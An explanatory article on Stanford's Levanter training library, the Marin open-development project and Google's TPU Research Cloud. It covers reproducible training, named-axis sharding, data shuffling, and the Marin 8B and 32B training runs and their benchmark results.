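# Levanter and Marin: open language-model training on TPUs granted by Google

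## What Levanter, Marin and the TPU Research Cloud are

Levanter is a free software library for training large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in June 2023. Marin, a project that began at Stanford in 2024, uses Levanter to build language models in public, publishing its code, data, logs and failed experiments during the work. The TPU Research Cloud (TRC) is a Google programme that lends researchers TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, for free. Marin trained its first two main models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on TPUs from that programme.

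Google supplies the chips, Levanter trains the models on them, and the people at Marin decide what to train and on which data. Marin is also the name of the project's software, which handles the work around training, such as collecting and filtering text and testing the finished model.

### A training run in outline

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and an "8B" model has about 8 billion of them. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how well it predicted each next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

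The loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 3.0 if it was one in twenty. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. If it is too high, the loss can jump or keep rising, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing time. Many teams keep the rate high for most of a run, then lower it in a final stage called the cooldown, when they usually also switch to better data.

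A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the training state, from which a run can resume. Published checkpoints also let outsiders study a model at different stages of training. Marin offers checkpoints of its 8B base model, which predicts text and has not been tuned to follow instructions, after 2.7 trillion tokens (nicknamed "kestrel"), 4.78 trillion ("jellyfish") and 12.7 trillion (the final version). Checkpoints matter even more on preemptible hardware, which the provider may take back at any moment, because preemption stops the run and any work since the last checkpoint is lost.

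Engineers count the work of training in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOPs per parameter per token, so an 8B model needs about 48 billion for every token it trains on. No machine spends all its time on that arithmetic, because chips also wait for data and for each other. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak speed that goes into the necessary work:

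MFU = (FLOPs per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second per chip)

About half is respectable. In *Levanter*, Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) reported 35.1% for a 345M-parameter model on an older generation of TPUs, 54.4% for a 13B model and 44.6% for a 65B model. They wrote that a large set of MosaicML results, on different hardware, usually fell between 45% and 55%.

### Google's terms and the names of its machines

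The lending programme dates from 2017, when Google called it the TensorFlow Research Cloud after its machine-learning software of the time. Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* offered a cluster of 1,000 "Cloud TPUs", free, for open research that needed more computing than its authors could otherwise get. The reasoning was that much more computation would let researchers invent new and more accurate kinds of model. In a later description, Google's *TPU Research Cloud*, the pool is "more than 1,000" devices, or thousands of chips. (A device in the 2017 sense held four chips.)

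Anyone may apply to the TPU Research Cloud. According to Google's *FAQ*, successful applicants receive free TPU quota, meaning permission to use TPUs up to a certain amount, "on a temporary basis". Google states no fixed period. Participants pay for the other cloud services they use, mainly the small ordinary computers that control the TPUs and the storage for training data. Google calls these costs "generally minimal", which is more plausible for a student project than for one that stores trillions of tokens.

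In return, participants must share their research publicly, give Google detailed feedback on the programme and the hardware, follow Google's AI Principles, and accept its general terms and privacy policy. A paper, some open code or a blog post is enough to meet the sharing requirement. It doesn't require participants to release their models, training data or failed attempts, so Marin is choosing to be much more open than it has to be.

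Google Cloud provides TPUs in slices, groups of linked chips that work as one machine. The slice names are easy to misread. For v4 and v5p, the number in the name counts TensorCores, the units inside a chip that do the arithmetic, and each chip has two. So Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists the v4-2048 slice with 1,024 chips, and Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* pairs 512 cores with 256 chips. A v5e chip has only one core, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v5e*, so the number in a v5e slice's name is also the number of chips.

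| Slice | Cores per chip | Chips | Peak speed (quadrillion FLOPs per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4-2048 | 2 | 1,024 | about 282 |
| v5p-512 | 2 | 256 | about 118 |
| v5e-256 | 1 | 256 | about 50 |

Partway through its 8B run, Marin moved from two v5e-256 slices to one v4-2048 (Kilaru and Hall, 2025, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*). The move doubled the number of chips, although the total in the slice names rose fourfold, from 512 to 2,048. Peak speed rose about 2.8 times. At an MFU of 50%, a v4-2048 would train an 8B model on roughly 2.9 million tokens a second.

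### From Levanter 1.0 to Open Athena

David Hall, Ivan Zhou and Percy Liang announced Levanter 1.0 on 16 June 2023. Many training libraries already existed, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which many other groups had adapted, and Google's T5X and MaxText. But Hall and colleagues found that none fully met three needs at once: code that people can easily read, efficient use of whatever chips CRFM could get, and runs that give exactly the same numbers when repeated, even after a preemption. They built Levanter on JAX, Google's open-source library for numerical computing, partly because it worked well on TPUs when TPU support in PyTorch, the more popular alternative, was "still uneven". By the time of the announcement, they had used Levanter to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

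Hall and Liang started Marin the following year. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) recalls that the plan was to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta had released in 2024, with a fully open-source model. Meta had far more people and chips than a university centre. TRC gave the project access to 512 v5e cores, or 512 chips, which Hall calls a dramatic jump in its computing resources.

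Liang introduced Marin in May 2025 on its website, marin.community. The 8B model came out the same month and matched or beat its target on most tests. The 32B run began in June. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that one person kept the run going on most days, whereas large model releases typically have hundreds of authors.

Marin had one full-time employee, who had to stay within reach of the training run even on holiday. Hall judged that the project had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure and whatever computing was available. Jeff Hammerbacher, chief executive of the nonprofit Open Athena, offered to take Marin in and pay for a proper staff while keeping the work public. Marin moved there in 2025 and had ten full-time staff by September 2026. Its largest model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture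 Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). That model ran on computing from a different donor, which Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) identifies as the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang.

### Open weights, open source and open development

"Open" has at least three meanings in AI. A model has open weights if anyone can download its finished parameters. Meta's Llama models are the standard example. Users can run and adapt them, but Meta has not published their training data. In the Air Street Press interview *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, Liang refused to call such models open source because that term requires full information about the data and the code that processed it.

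Test scores mean little if the test questions were in the training data, a fault researchers call contamination, and outsiders can only check for it if they can search the data. Liang had worked on a survey of 30 major language models, of which only nine came with enough information to tell whether their reported scores were meaningful. He also pointed to GPT-4, which solved programming-contest problems perfectly when they dated from before 2021 and scored zero on newer ones.

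Marin uses "open source" to mean that a model's weights, training code and training data are all public. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, meet that standard. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that their releases include the full training data, the training process and the checkpoints. InfoQ (2025) reported that Olmo 3's training data totaled 9.3 trillion tokens.

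Marin adds open development, meaning that it publishes abandoned ideas and the reasons for each decision as the work happens, before anyone knows whether the run will succeed. An open-source release usually arrives when the model is done and tends to leave these out. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), Marin was not the first project to train a model in public, since BLOOM (a multilingual model from 2022) and OLMo had already published logs and checkpoints. Huxiu considers it new that Marin made this its normal way of working.

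### From an issue to a run

Marin organises its work on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A person with an idea first opens an issue, a numbered public discussion, describing what the experiment should test. Someone then writes the experiment as a pull request, a proposed change to Marin's code. Others review it in public and can object before the experiment uses any chip time. Once the proposal is approved, the run starts and sends its measurements to Weights & Biases, a site for training logs, where anyone can watch how the loss changes. The conclusion is recorded with the original issue.

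In issue 845, for example, Marin tested whether a model would improve if its cooldown data included Wikipedia articles in Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings and lists. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* gives the result as "No major improvement compared to control." Two similar experiments, on research papers and on question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange, ended the same way. A conventional technical report might well have omitted all three, and another team could then have used its own computing to find out the same thing.

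The record is uneven, though. People at Marin curate the list by hand from a partly automatic draft, and it covers only experiments with at least one run or report. Several entries have no conclusion, and one, on a filter for choosing good Stack Exchange pages, has the note "seems like a loose end". Even if everything is public, an outsider may need some effort to understand it.

The code in a pull request describes more than the training itself. It lays out the experiment as a chain of steps, each of which names the earlier steps whose output it needs. In simplified form:

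raw web pages → extracted text → filtered text → tokens → trained model → test scores

SourcePulse's *marin by marin-community* compares the arrangement to a Makefile, the file in which programmers list what a computer must build and what each item is built from. The software works out the order from the links, so no step starts before its inputs exist. Chains can also branch, so a comparison such as the Wikipedia one, which needs two training steps, with and without the new text, can start both from the same checkpoint. The links can never form a circle, because a step would then have to wait for its own result. A reader can trace any test score back, link by link, to the raw data behind it.

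Outsiders can join in at any of these points. One way is through Marin's speedrun, an ongoing contest to find the fastest way to train a model to a given quality, open to anyone with a new model design or training procedure. The idea comes from an earlier contest around nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Entrants don't need a large machine because they can use small models, although a technique that speeds up training for a small model may not help with a large one.

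### Was Marin 8B the first fully open JAX model?

Google gave the July 2025 post by Kilaru and Hall the subtitle "The first fully open model developed using JAX". Srikanth Kilaru is a product manager for Google's machine-learning software, so the phrase advertises JAX as well as Marin. Two earlier models count against the claim that Marin was first.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021. It trained the model on a public text collection called the Pile, using its own JAX library, mesh-transformer-jax. In 2023 two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, released OpenLLaMA, an imitation of Meta's first Llama. They trained it on RedPajama, another public dataset, with the JAX library EasyLM. The 2023 announcement of Levanter lists both libraries among its predecessors.

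If "fully open" means that weights, code and data are all public, the claim is false, and GPT-J held the title four years earlier. Liang himself had named GPT-J as an example of "truly open-source work" in the Air Street Press interview, although his standard there was fairly low, requiring a team to release only some of its training data.

A stricter definition does not make the phrase accurate. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as fully open and sovereign only if every dataset and every computation that led to it is public, with no proprietary dependencies. GPT-J and OpenLLaMA do well by that test, at least as things stood when they were released. Marin's instruction-following 8B model is more doubtful, because its tuning data includes dolphin-r1, a dataset with answers written by DeepSeek's R1 model, and DeepSeek has not published R1's training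 data. Lin and colleagues accept that the tracing has to stop somewhere and that where it stops is a judgement call. A lenient reader could therefore count Marin's model as fully open, but any reading that did so would also have to include GPT-J.

The claim does hold under the definition in Kilaru and Hall's post, which extends openness to the "complete journey" of a model, including its experiments and training logs. Neither GPT-J nor OpenLLaMA came with a running public record of experiments, decisions and failures. Marin 8B was the first JAX model to come out of open development, but "fully open" is a misleading way to describe that. On its software page, Marin also claims that this was the first open-source 8B model to outperform Llama 3.1 8B, a separate claim that depends on test scores.

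## Writing a training run that can be repeated exactly

Levanter's three aims are readable code, efficient use of many chips and exact repetition of training runs. Exact repetition is the most unusual of the three, but it's of limited use on its own, because a program with a hidden mistake will repeat the mistake exactly too.

### A mistake that raises no error

Training programs keep their numbers in arrays, which are grids with one or more dimensions. Most numerical libraries, including JAX, identify the dimensions by position (first, second and so on). Hall and colleagues' 2023 announcement includes a short program that shows how this can go wrong. The program multiplies 128 examples of 64 numbers each by a column of 64 weights to get one prediction per example. Then it subtracts the 128 correct answers, squares the differences and averages them.

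The predictions have the shape (128, 1), meaning 128 rows and one column, while the answers have the shape (128), a plain list. When two arrays differ in shape, JAX repeats their values to make the shapes match, a convention called broadcasting. Here it treats the answers as a row and repeats that row 128 times, then does the same with the column of predictions. The subtraction therefore yields 128 × 128 = 16,384 differences, every prediction minus every answer, instead of the 128 the programmer wanted. JAX raises no error, and averaging the differences gives a single plausible number.

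Suppose the correct answers for two examples are 1 and 3, and the model predicts both correctly. The true error is zero, but the program computes the differences 0, −2, 2 and 0, whose squares average 2. If the model instead predicted 2 both times, the program would report an error of only 1. Training would therefore push every prediction towards the average answer, and the loss would fall while the model got worse. Hall and colleagues wrote that they had each lost several days to this exact bug.

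Haliax, Levanter's companion library, gives every dimension a name as well as a size. In the corrected program, the examples have a "batch" axis of size 128 and a "feature" axis of size 64. The programmer multiplies over "feature", which leaves the predictions with only the "batch" axis. The answers also have a "batch" axis, so Haliax pairs each prediction with its own answer. A leftover axis of length 1 would do no harm because it would have a different name. A programmer can still average over the wrong axis, but anyone reading the code can see which one it was.

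Names also make code easier to reuse. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from other tokens in the text. In minGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy, the attention code swaps and reshapes dimensions by number, and the code would still run but give wrong results if someone left out the last swap. The Haliax version names only the axes it works on, so the same function handles one text or a whole batch. A small drawback is that one array can't have two axes called "position". Attention compares the positions in a text with each other, so in the example in Haliax's documentation the programmer has to rename one of the axes "key_position".

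### Splitting a model by name

Training a model takes much more memory than the finished model does. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) estimates that a typical setup uses 16 bytes per parameter. This covers two copies of the parameters at different precision, the gradients (the direction in which each parameter should move) and the running averages that the optimizer keeps. At that rate, an 8B model needs about 128 billion bytes and a 32B model about 512 billion. Even an Nvidia B200, a far larger chip than the TPUs Marin borrowed, holds only about 200 billion.

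Levanter mainly uses fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip keeps only a slice of the parameters and works on its own share of the batch. Before computing a layer, the chips collect the missing parameters from each other, then discard them afterwards. During the backward pass they add up their gradients, and each chip updates its own slice.

Programmers often have to write the communication between chips into the model's code. With Haliax, they instead map the names of array axes to directions in a grid of chips, usually named "data" and "model". The map {"embed": "data"} splits every parameter array along its "embed" axis, the width of the model's internal representation, and spreads the pieces along the grid's "data" direction. During computation, a different map, {"batch": "data"}, divides the texts among the chips instead. JAX's compiler, XLA, works out the necessary communication.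 Hall and colleagues needed about ten extra lines of code.

Adding another kind of splitting means adding entries to the map. For example, eight chips in a four-by-two grid might hold a matrix from Marin 8B with 4,096 entries along "embed" and 14,336 along "mlp", the axis of the layer's inner units. Under {"embed": "data"}, each chip stores a 1,024 by 14,336 piece, and two chips store each piece. Adding {"mlp": "model"} shrinks the pieces to 1,024 by 7,168 and removes the duplicates. Two chips now also share the arithmetic of each layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. The model's code stays the same. By 2025, according to Kilaru and Hall, changing the split took a few lines in a configuration file.

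A readable program could still be a slow one, so Hall and colleagues measured Levanter's speed on a TPU v3-256, a slice of 128 chips:

| Parameters | Hardware FLOP utilization | Model FLOP utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 345M | 51.4% | 35.1% |
| 750M | 54.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.4B | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 6.7B | 71.5% | 47.3% |
| 13B | 77.1% | 54.4% |
| 20B | 53.8% | 50.9% |
| 65B | 55.5% | 44.6% |

Hardware utilization also counts arithmetic that the chips do twice. To save memory, a training program can throw away intermediate results and recompute them later, which keeps the chips busy without training the model any faster. Small models left the hardware partly idle. Google's MaxText, a library written for speed, reached 53.2% to 56.7% with a 22B model on newer TPUs, so Levanter had given up little efficiency for legibility. The 65B figure comes only from a speed test, and Hall and colleagues noted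 that training such a model on that slice would take "quite a while".

These numbers are now out of date. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reported 57.4% for a 7B model on v5p chips. Marin's 535B model reached 21.5% on Nvidia hardware, but it is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The team first planned a 360B model, the largest that would fit in one rack with FSDP alone. With FSDP, the chips repeatedly copy the experts' parameters to each other. Expert parallelism instead leaves the experts in place and sends the tokens to them, which allowed the larger model. A map can assign each expert to a chip, but where a token goes depends on the token, so Wojdyla's team wrote its own low-level code to send the tokens between chips. To keep the traffic manageable, that code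 drops 3.4% of the token-to-expert assignments.

### What an exact repeat requires

A training run that can be repeated exactly, down to the last bit, is called bitwise deterministic. This is mainly useful for debugging. If the loss suddenly jumps, the cause may be a bug, a strange batch of text, the state of the optimizer or bad luck. With a deterministic program, an engineer can go back to a checkpoint, replay the run to the same jump, change one thing and try again. Without determinism, the jump may disappear on its own, so the engineer can't tell whether the change fixed it.

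Some faults are rare enough to make this a serious problem. While preparing the 535B model on GPUs, Dial found one that occurred roughly once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. A calculation spread across several chips gave a wrong result, and the output layer's parameters collapsed in magnitude.

To repeat a run exactly, Levanter first has to produce the same random numbers each time. Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value. JAX requires the programmer to supply that value, called a key, and the same key always gives the same numbers. Levanter derives all its keys from one main generator and saves the generator's state in every checkpoint, along with the parameters and the optimizer's state. The optimizer's state is needed because AdamW, the method Marin used for its 8B model, bases each update partly on running averages of earlier gradients. Without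 those averages, a resumed run would differ from the original at the next step.

The code must match as well. Levanter logs the identifier of the exact code version, the configuration and a list of the installed packages.

Before a model can train on text, a program must turn the text into tokens and pack them into sequences of equal length. If the program does this during training without storing the results, it has trouble resuming, because it must either start again from the beginning of the data or keep track of its place in every file. Levanter also prepares data during training, but it stores the results in a cache and can fetch any batch from there directly. Hall and colleagues wrote that the cache is the same even when different machines prepare it. Kilaru and Hall point to another benefit, that researchers can look up which texts a model was trained on at a given moment and study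 their effect.

As a demonstration, Hall and colleagues plotted four copies of one training run, with several interruptions and restarts. The curves overlap so exactly that only one is visible.

### How far the guarantee goes

Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Marin did most of the 8B model's arithmetic at similarly low precision, in bfloat16, a format with between two and three significant digits, although it kept the parameters at higher precision. A different number or type of chips can add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny differences that result grow over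 thousands of training steps.

In 2023, Hall and colleagues therefore promised exact repeatability only on "the same hardware configuration", such as a v3-32 or a v3-256. Kilaru and Hall's claim in Google's July 2025 post sounds much broader. They wrote that Marin 8B had moved between slices and "hardware types" while "maintaining bit-for-bit reproducibility across preemptions".

The 2023 promise is the one to rely on. According to Levanter's current documentation, the library is deterministic "on TPU", and resuming on a different number of hosts (the ordinary computers that control the chips) "breaks reproducibility for now". Marin 8B's move from v5e to v4 chips changed both the type and the number of chips. Kilaru and Hall may have meant that each stretch of the run is repeatable on the hardware that originally ran it, which is consistent with the documentation. In that case, repeating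 the whole run exactly would require two v5e-256 slices and then a v4-2048, which few people can get. The documentation contains no promise of determinism on Nvidia chips, which Marin had moved to by the time of its largest model.

A run can also be repeated less exactly, as Google tried in 2026. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Olmo 3 7B with PyTorch on GPUs. Amirkhanyan and colleagues trained it again with MaxText on TPUs, over about 5.93 trillion tokens, starting from the institute's initial parameters. The runs could not match exactly, because even before training, with the same parameters loaded, the two programs gave the same most likely next token only 98.75% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the models on held-out tests, which use text that neither model has trained on, and found that they matched.

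Held-out tests also exposed an error that was not visible in the training loss. At one point the MaxText run seemed to be outperforming the original, but a bug in its data loader was letting the model memorize text. Repeating that run exactly would have produced the same misleading result.

Amirkhanyan and colleagues still wanted exactness within their own run. After a machine failed, the program went back to a checkpoint and repeated 127 steps. The logged losses matched to three decimal places, which is a weaker test than comparing every bit. Bitwise repetition is mainly useful to the people running the training. An outsider checking whether a published recipe works learns more from a match on held-out tests, because it shows that the result holds with different software and chips.

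### Shuffling without a list

A dataset usually keeps similar texts together, so a training program has to shuffle it. It could store a random list of positions, but for a huge dataset the list itself becomes a burden. Levanter used a formula instead:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

Here N is the number of items, x is a place in the training order, and p(x) is the item that goes there. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 2, the order is 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. Every item appears exactly once, which always happens if a and N have no common factor greater than 1. With a = 4, the order would repeat 2, 6, 0, 4, 8, and half the items would never appear.

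This shuffle takes little compute and is stateless, so the program can work out the billionth item without knowing the ones before it. A run can therefore resume at any point in exactly the right order. But the order isn't very random, since each step moves the same distance through the data. If a is 1, the program reads the items in sequence, and if a is 9, it reads them backwards. In a large dataset, any a close to 0 or to N has a similar effect, so long stretches of training draw on neighbouring texts.

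Late in Marin's 32B run, during a first attempt at the cooldown, the training loss moved to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. Marin had normally seen that pattern after a change in the data mixture, but nobody had changed the mixture. It couldn't have drifted, because Levanter draws a fixed proportion from each dataset. The most likely explanation was that the shuffle had reached a stretch of unusually similar texts within one or more of the datasets.

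Marin went back to step 160,000 and switched to a Feistel shuffle, a method from cryptography. It splits the binary form of a position into two halves, L and R, and scrambles them over several rounds. In one common form, each round does this:

new L = R
new R = L + F(R, key)

F can be almost any scrambling function, and the addition wraps round so that the result stays within range. In a small example, the positions run from 0 to 15 and each equals 4L + R, with L and R between 0 and 3. F is R² + 1, and all sums are taken mod 4. Position 6 has the halves 1 and 2, and one round turns them into 2 and 2, which is position 10. Position 7 goes to 15 and position 8 goes to 3, so neighbours no longer stay a fixed distance apart. The old R becomes the new L, so anyone with the key can recompute F and subtract it from the new R to recover the old L. Because each round can be reversed in this way, no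 two positions can end up in the same place.

The Feistel shuffle is still stateless, and the same keys always give the same order, so Marin's runs are as repeatable as before. The jump in the loss did not return, and Google's account of the run says the new shuffle fixed the problem "completely". Marin also reported lower losses on all its held-out text, but it had replaced some of the mathematical data at the same restart and added Python code later, so that improvement can't all be due to the shuffle. The absence of the jump is better evidence for the shuffle, since a bad order would produce a sudden shift without any change in the mixture.

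### Where the code is now

Hall and colleagues merged Levanter's repository into Marin's in November 2025, according to their notice on the old one, and the code is now in the folder lib/levanter. In *"Workspace" monorepo plan*, ryan-williams scheduled Haliax to follow as lib/haliax, and it was there by March 2026. People can still install the two libraries separately from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, as marin-levanter and marin-haliax.

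Marin's newer models use less of both. The 8B model took its whole architecture from Levanter, which has its own version of Meta's Llama design. In 2026, Marin writes models in a separate codebase called Grug. Marin's *tiny-stories*, a template for beginners, trains a Grug model with about 30 million parameters on short stories. The model and the training procedure have their own files, and Levanter supplies the data cache and the general training settings.

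Grug's mixture-of-experts code borrows a little more. A March 2026 change, *grug/moe* (dlwh, 2026), tested it with Levanter's fast loss routine and gmm_sharded, a Haliax function that multiplies tokens by the experts' parameters. The Haliax function failed on the first step on an Nvidia GPU. An AI coding agent replaced it with a general JAX operation, and a small test then ran for its full ten steps.

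The 535B model was probably written in a similar style. Dial describes it as building on "the Marin stack in JAX", and the output layer's collapse came from an ordinary JAX function that measures the size of an array. The team fixed it by specifying in the code how the array was split across the chips, which Haliax would have handled through axis names. Levanter's data handling has therefore lasted better in Marin's work than the named axes that first distinguished the library.

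## Training Marin 8B and Marin 32B

Marin changed the data, settings and design of its models while they were training. The 8B run tolerated nearly all of these changes. That success made the team overconfident when it applied the same recipe to the 32B model, which is four times the size.

### Starting before the recipe was ready

When the 8B run began, the Marin team didn't know which data and settings would work best. Better datasets were still in preparation, both at Marin and elsewhere, so the team started with what it had and planned to improve the mixture during training. It called this the "Tootsie" process, after Tootsie Rolls, a sweet whose makers mix a little of each day's batch into the next. The team chose the model's size to fit the computing it had reserved, which was enough for about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

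A flexible learning-rate schedule let the Marin team train without fixing the run's length in advance. Many schedules require a fixed length because they lower the rate gradually over the whole run. The team instead kept the rate high until it wanted a finished model, then started a cooldown. It later divided the run into five phases, none of them planned. The main datasets, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, are public collections of filtered web text.

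| Phase | Tokens (trillions) | Main data | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0–2.7 | 92.6% DCLM, plus code and maths | DCLM was the best public dataset at the time |
| Ocelot | 2.7–3.78 | Same | A larger slice allowed bigger batches |
| Jellyfish (cooldown) | 3.78–4.78 | 70% selected DCLM and code, 30% papers, maths and reference text | DCLM was running low |
| Phoenix | 4.78–11.1 | Nemotron-CC and code | More training time became available |
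| Starling (cooldown) | 11.1–12.7 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% papers, maths, code and questions with answers | Training time was running out |

During Kestrel, the team also ran a cooldown of 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to see how good the model would be if training ended there. When the team doubled the length of both the cooldowns and the cycle, the loss fell on test text that resembled the training data but rose on text from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The loss rose partly because some of those test texts ended with a space. The training texts did not, and the longer cooldown had made the model more confident that no space would follow.

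In Ocelot, Marin tripled the batch from about 4 million to 12 million tokens and raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0017, scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size. The team also found that the model had been using Llama 2's settings for encoding token positions and switched to Llama 3's mid-run, after which the loss spiked briefly. The riskiest change was probably at the start of Phoenix, when the team raised the learning rate tenfold on a model that had already cooled down and gave it a new dataset. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. Without a second full run on a fixed recipe, though, nobody can tell how much these changes hurt the model.

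### What counts as good data

Marin tested candidate text for its cooldowns by giving a mostly trained model a short cooldown on 70% ordinary web text and 30% of the new source. Research papers and Wikipedia improved the model's loss on similar writing but lowered its scores on general tests.

The team thought this happened because the tests often give a model a few solved questions before a new one. That format is common on the web but rare in papers and encyclopedias, so replacing web text with "high-quality" text would have given the model less practice with it. Marin therefore added FLAN, a Google dataset of tasks written as instructions with answers. The best mixture was 70% web text, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text. A mixture with 30% FLAN and no high-quality text did worse than web text alone, so FLAN helped only when combined with high-quality text.

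The team didn't immediately act on this result. It left FLAN out of the Jellyfish cooldown because it distrusted the dataset's repetitive templates, and it also excluded some artificially generated maths problems. Jellyfish scored 65.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, close to Llama 3.1 8B's 66.4%, but did less well in maths. The team then added both datasets in a short side run. The score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, rose from 50.9% to 61.1%, while FLAN made almost no difference to MMLU. The small tests had been useful for identifying what might help, but not for predicting the size of the gain. Starling included the maths problems and 3% FLAN.

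### A rising loss and a growing output layer

Marin's early attempts to tune the model to follow instructions went badly. The team suspected that the learning rate hadn't fallen far enough during Jellyfish, since its final value of 0.00017 was still closer to OLMo 2 7B's peak rate than to that model's final rate. The team therefore trained the model on another 100 billion tokens while lowering the rate tenfold. Instruction tuning improved, but the training loss slowly began to rise, which shouldn't happen as the learning rate falls.

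Resetting the optimizer didn't help, and neither did removing weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters. A second attempt with a slightly higher final learning rate failed in the same way. The team then recorded the size of the parameters in each part of the model and found that the output layer was growing out of control.

This layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The model turns the logits y into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

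pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of e^(yⱼ) over all tokens

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give two tokens probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 102 and 100. The ordinary loss is identical in both cases, so it does nothing to stop the logits drifting. Marin added a penalty called z-loss:

z-loss = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

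The penalty is about 0.0005 for the first pair and 1.04 for the second, so training now pulls the logits back. The loss stopped rising. Marin used z-loss throughout the Starling cooldown, which lowered the learning rate to 0.000017.

Google researchers had proposed z-loss in 2022 for PaLM, a much larger model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the fault in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, where it appeared towards the end of training. They triggered it with very high learning rates, whereas Marin encountered it at very low ones, so the causes may differ somewhat. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), runaway logits can cause either a sudden spike in the loss, followed by a recovery, or a slow rise like Marin's.

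Marin had originally left out z-loss for simplicity, but made it the default after a later experiment found that it "seems not harmful". The 535B model also needed z-loss. Its optimizer limited the size of the output layer's parameters, but Dial found that without z-loss, the loss still diverged in long runs because a scaling factor just before that layer kept growing.

### How Marin 8B scored

| Model | Average on 19 tests | MMLU (five examples) | GSM8K |
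|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 66.6 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 66.4 | 56.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.9 | 63.9 | 67.6 |

Marin 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of the 19 tests, tied on two and lost on three. The team later reported the same 14 wins in a post on Google's blog. The lead is small, and four of the wins were by less than one percentage point. The list also includes MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, twice each with different numbers of example questions, and Marin won all four comparisons.

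Contamination also makes the scores less certain. The Marin project warned that questions from many of these tests appear in DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Dolmino, the Allen Institute's cooldown collection. Llama 3 had the same problem, so contamination doesn't necessarily favour Marin, but nobody knows how much it helped each model.

The Allen Institute independently tested both models for *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its own new models. Marin 8B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on 25 of 39 tests, so its lead persists under different tests and prompts, although individual results change. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Marin 8B was four points ahead in Marin's own testing but seven points behind in the institute's.

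The instruction-following version was less competitive. It averaged 43.8% on ten tests, against 50.0% for Tulu, the Allen Institute's tuned version of Llama 3.1. Meta's own tuned Llama averaged only 39.8%, mainly because it scored 0.6% on a coding test with strict rules about answer format. Without the two tests most affected by such formatting rules, Meta's model averaged 46.8%, against 46.2% for Marin's.

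### Loss spikes in the 32B run

For the 32B model, Marin reused the 8B recipe with Nemotron-CC as the main dataset and z-loss from the start. Each training step processed about 34 million tokens. The loss fell as expected, but it spiked much more often than in the 8B run.

After Liang posted a plot of the loss, some people told the team that the run was doomed, others were less sure, and several whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. According to Marin's June 2025 account, *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, the team continued because the loss recovered quickly after each spike, the model was well ahead of the 8B run for the same amount of computing, and trial runs with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had been smooth.

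The team still tried to reduce the spikes. According to Marin's retrospective, large gradients usually came just before them, so at step 56,400 the team lowered the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly the normal level, but the spikes continued. Unusually large parameter updates came even earlier than the large gradients; the two can differ because the optimizer rescales each gradient before applying it. From about step 72,200, the team therefore reduced any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. It also tried skipping such steps, a method from the OLMo project. These measures may have made the spikes smaller but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the update limit for a few thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made the problem worse.

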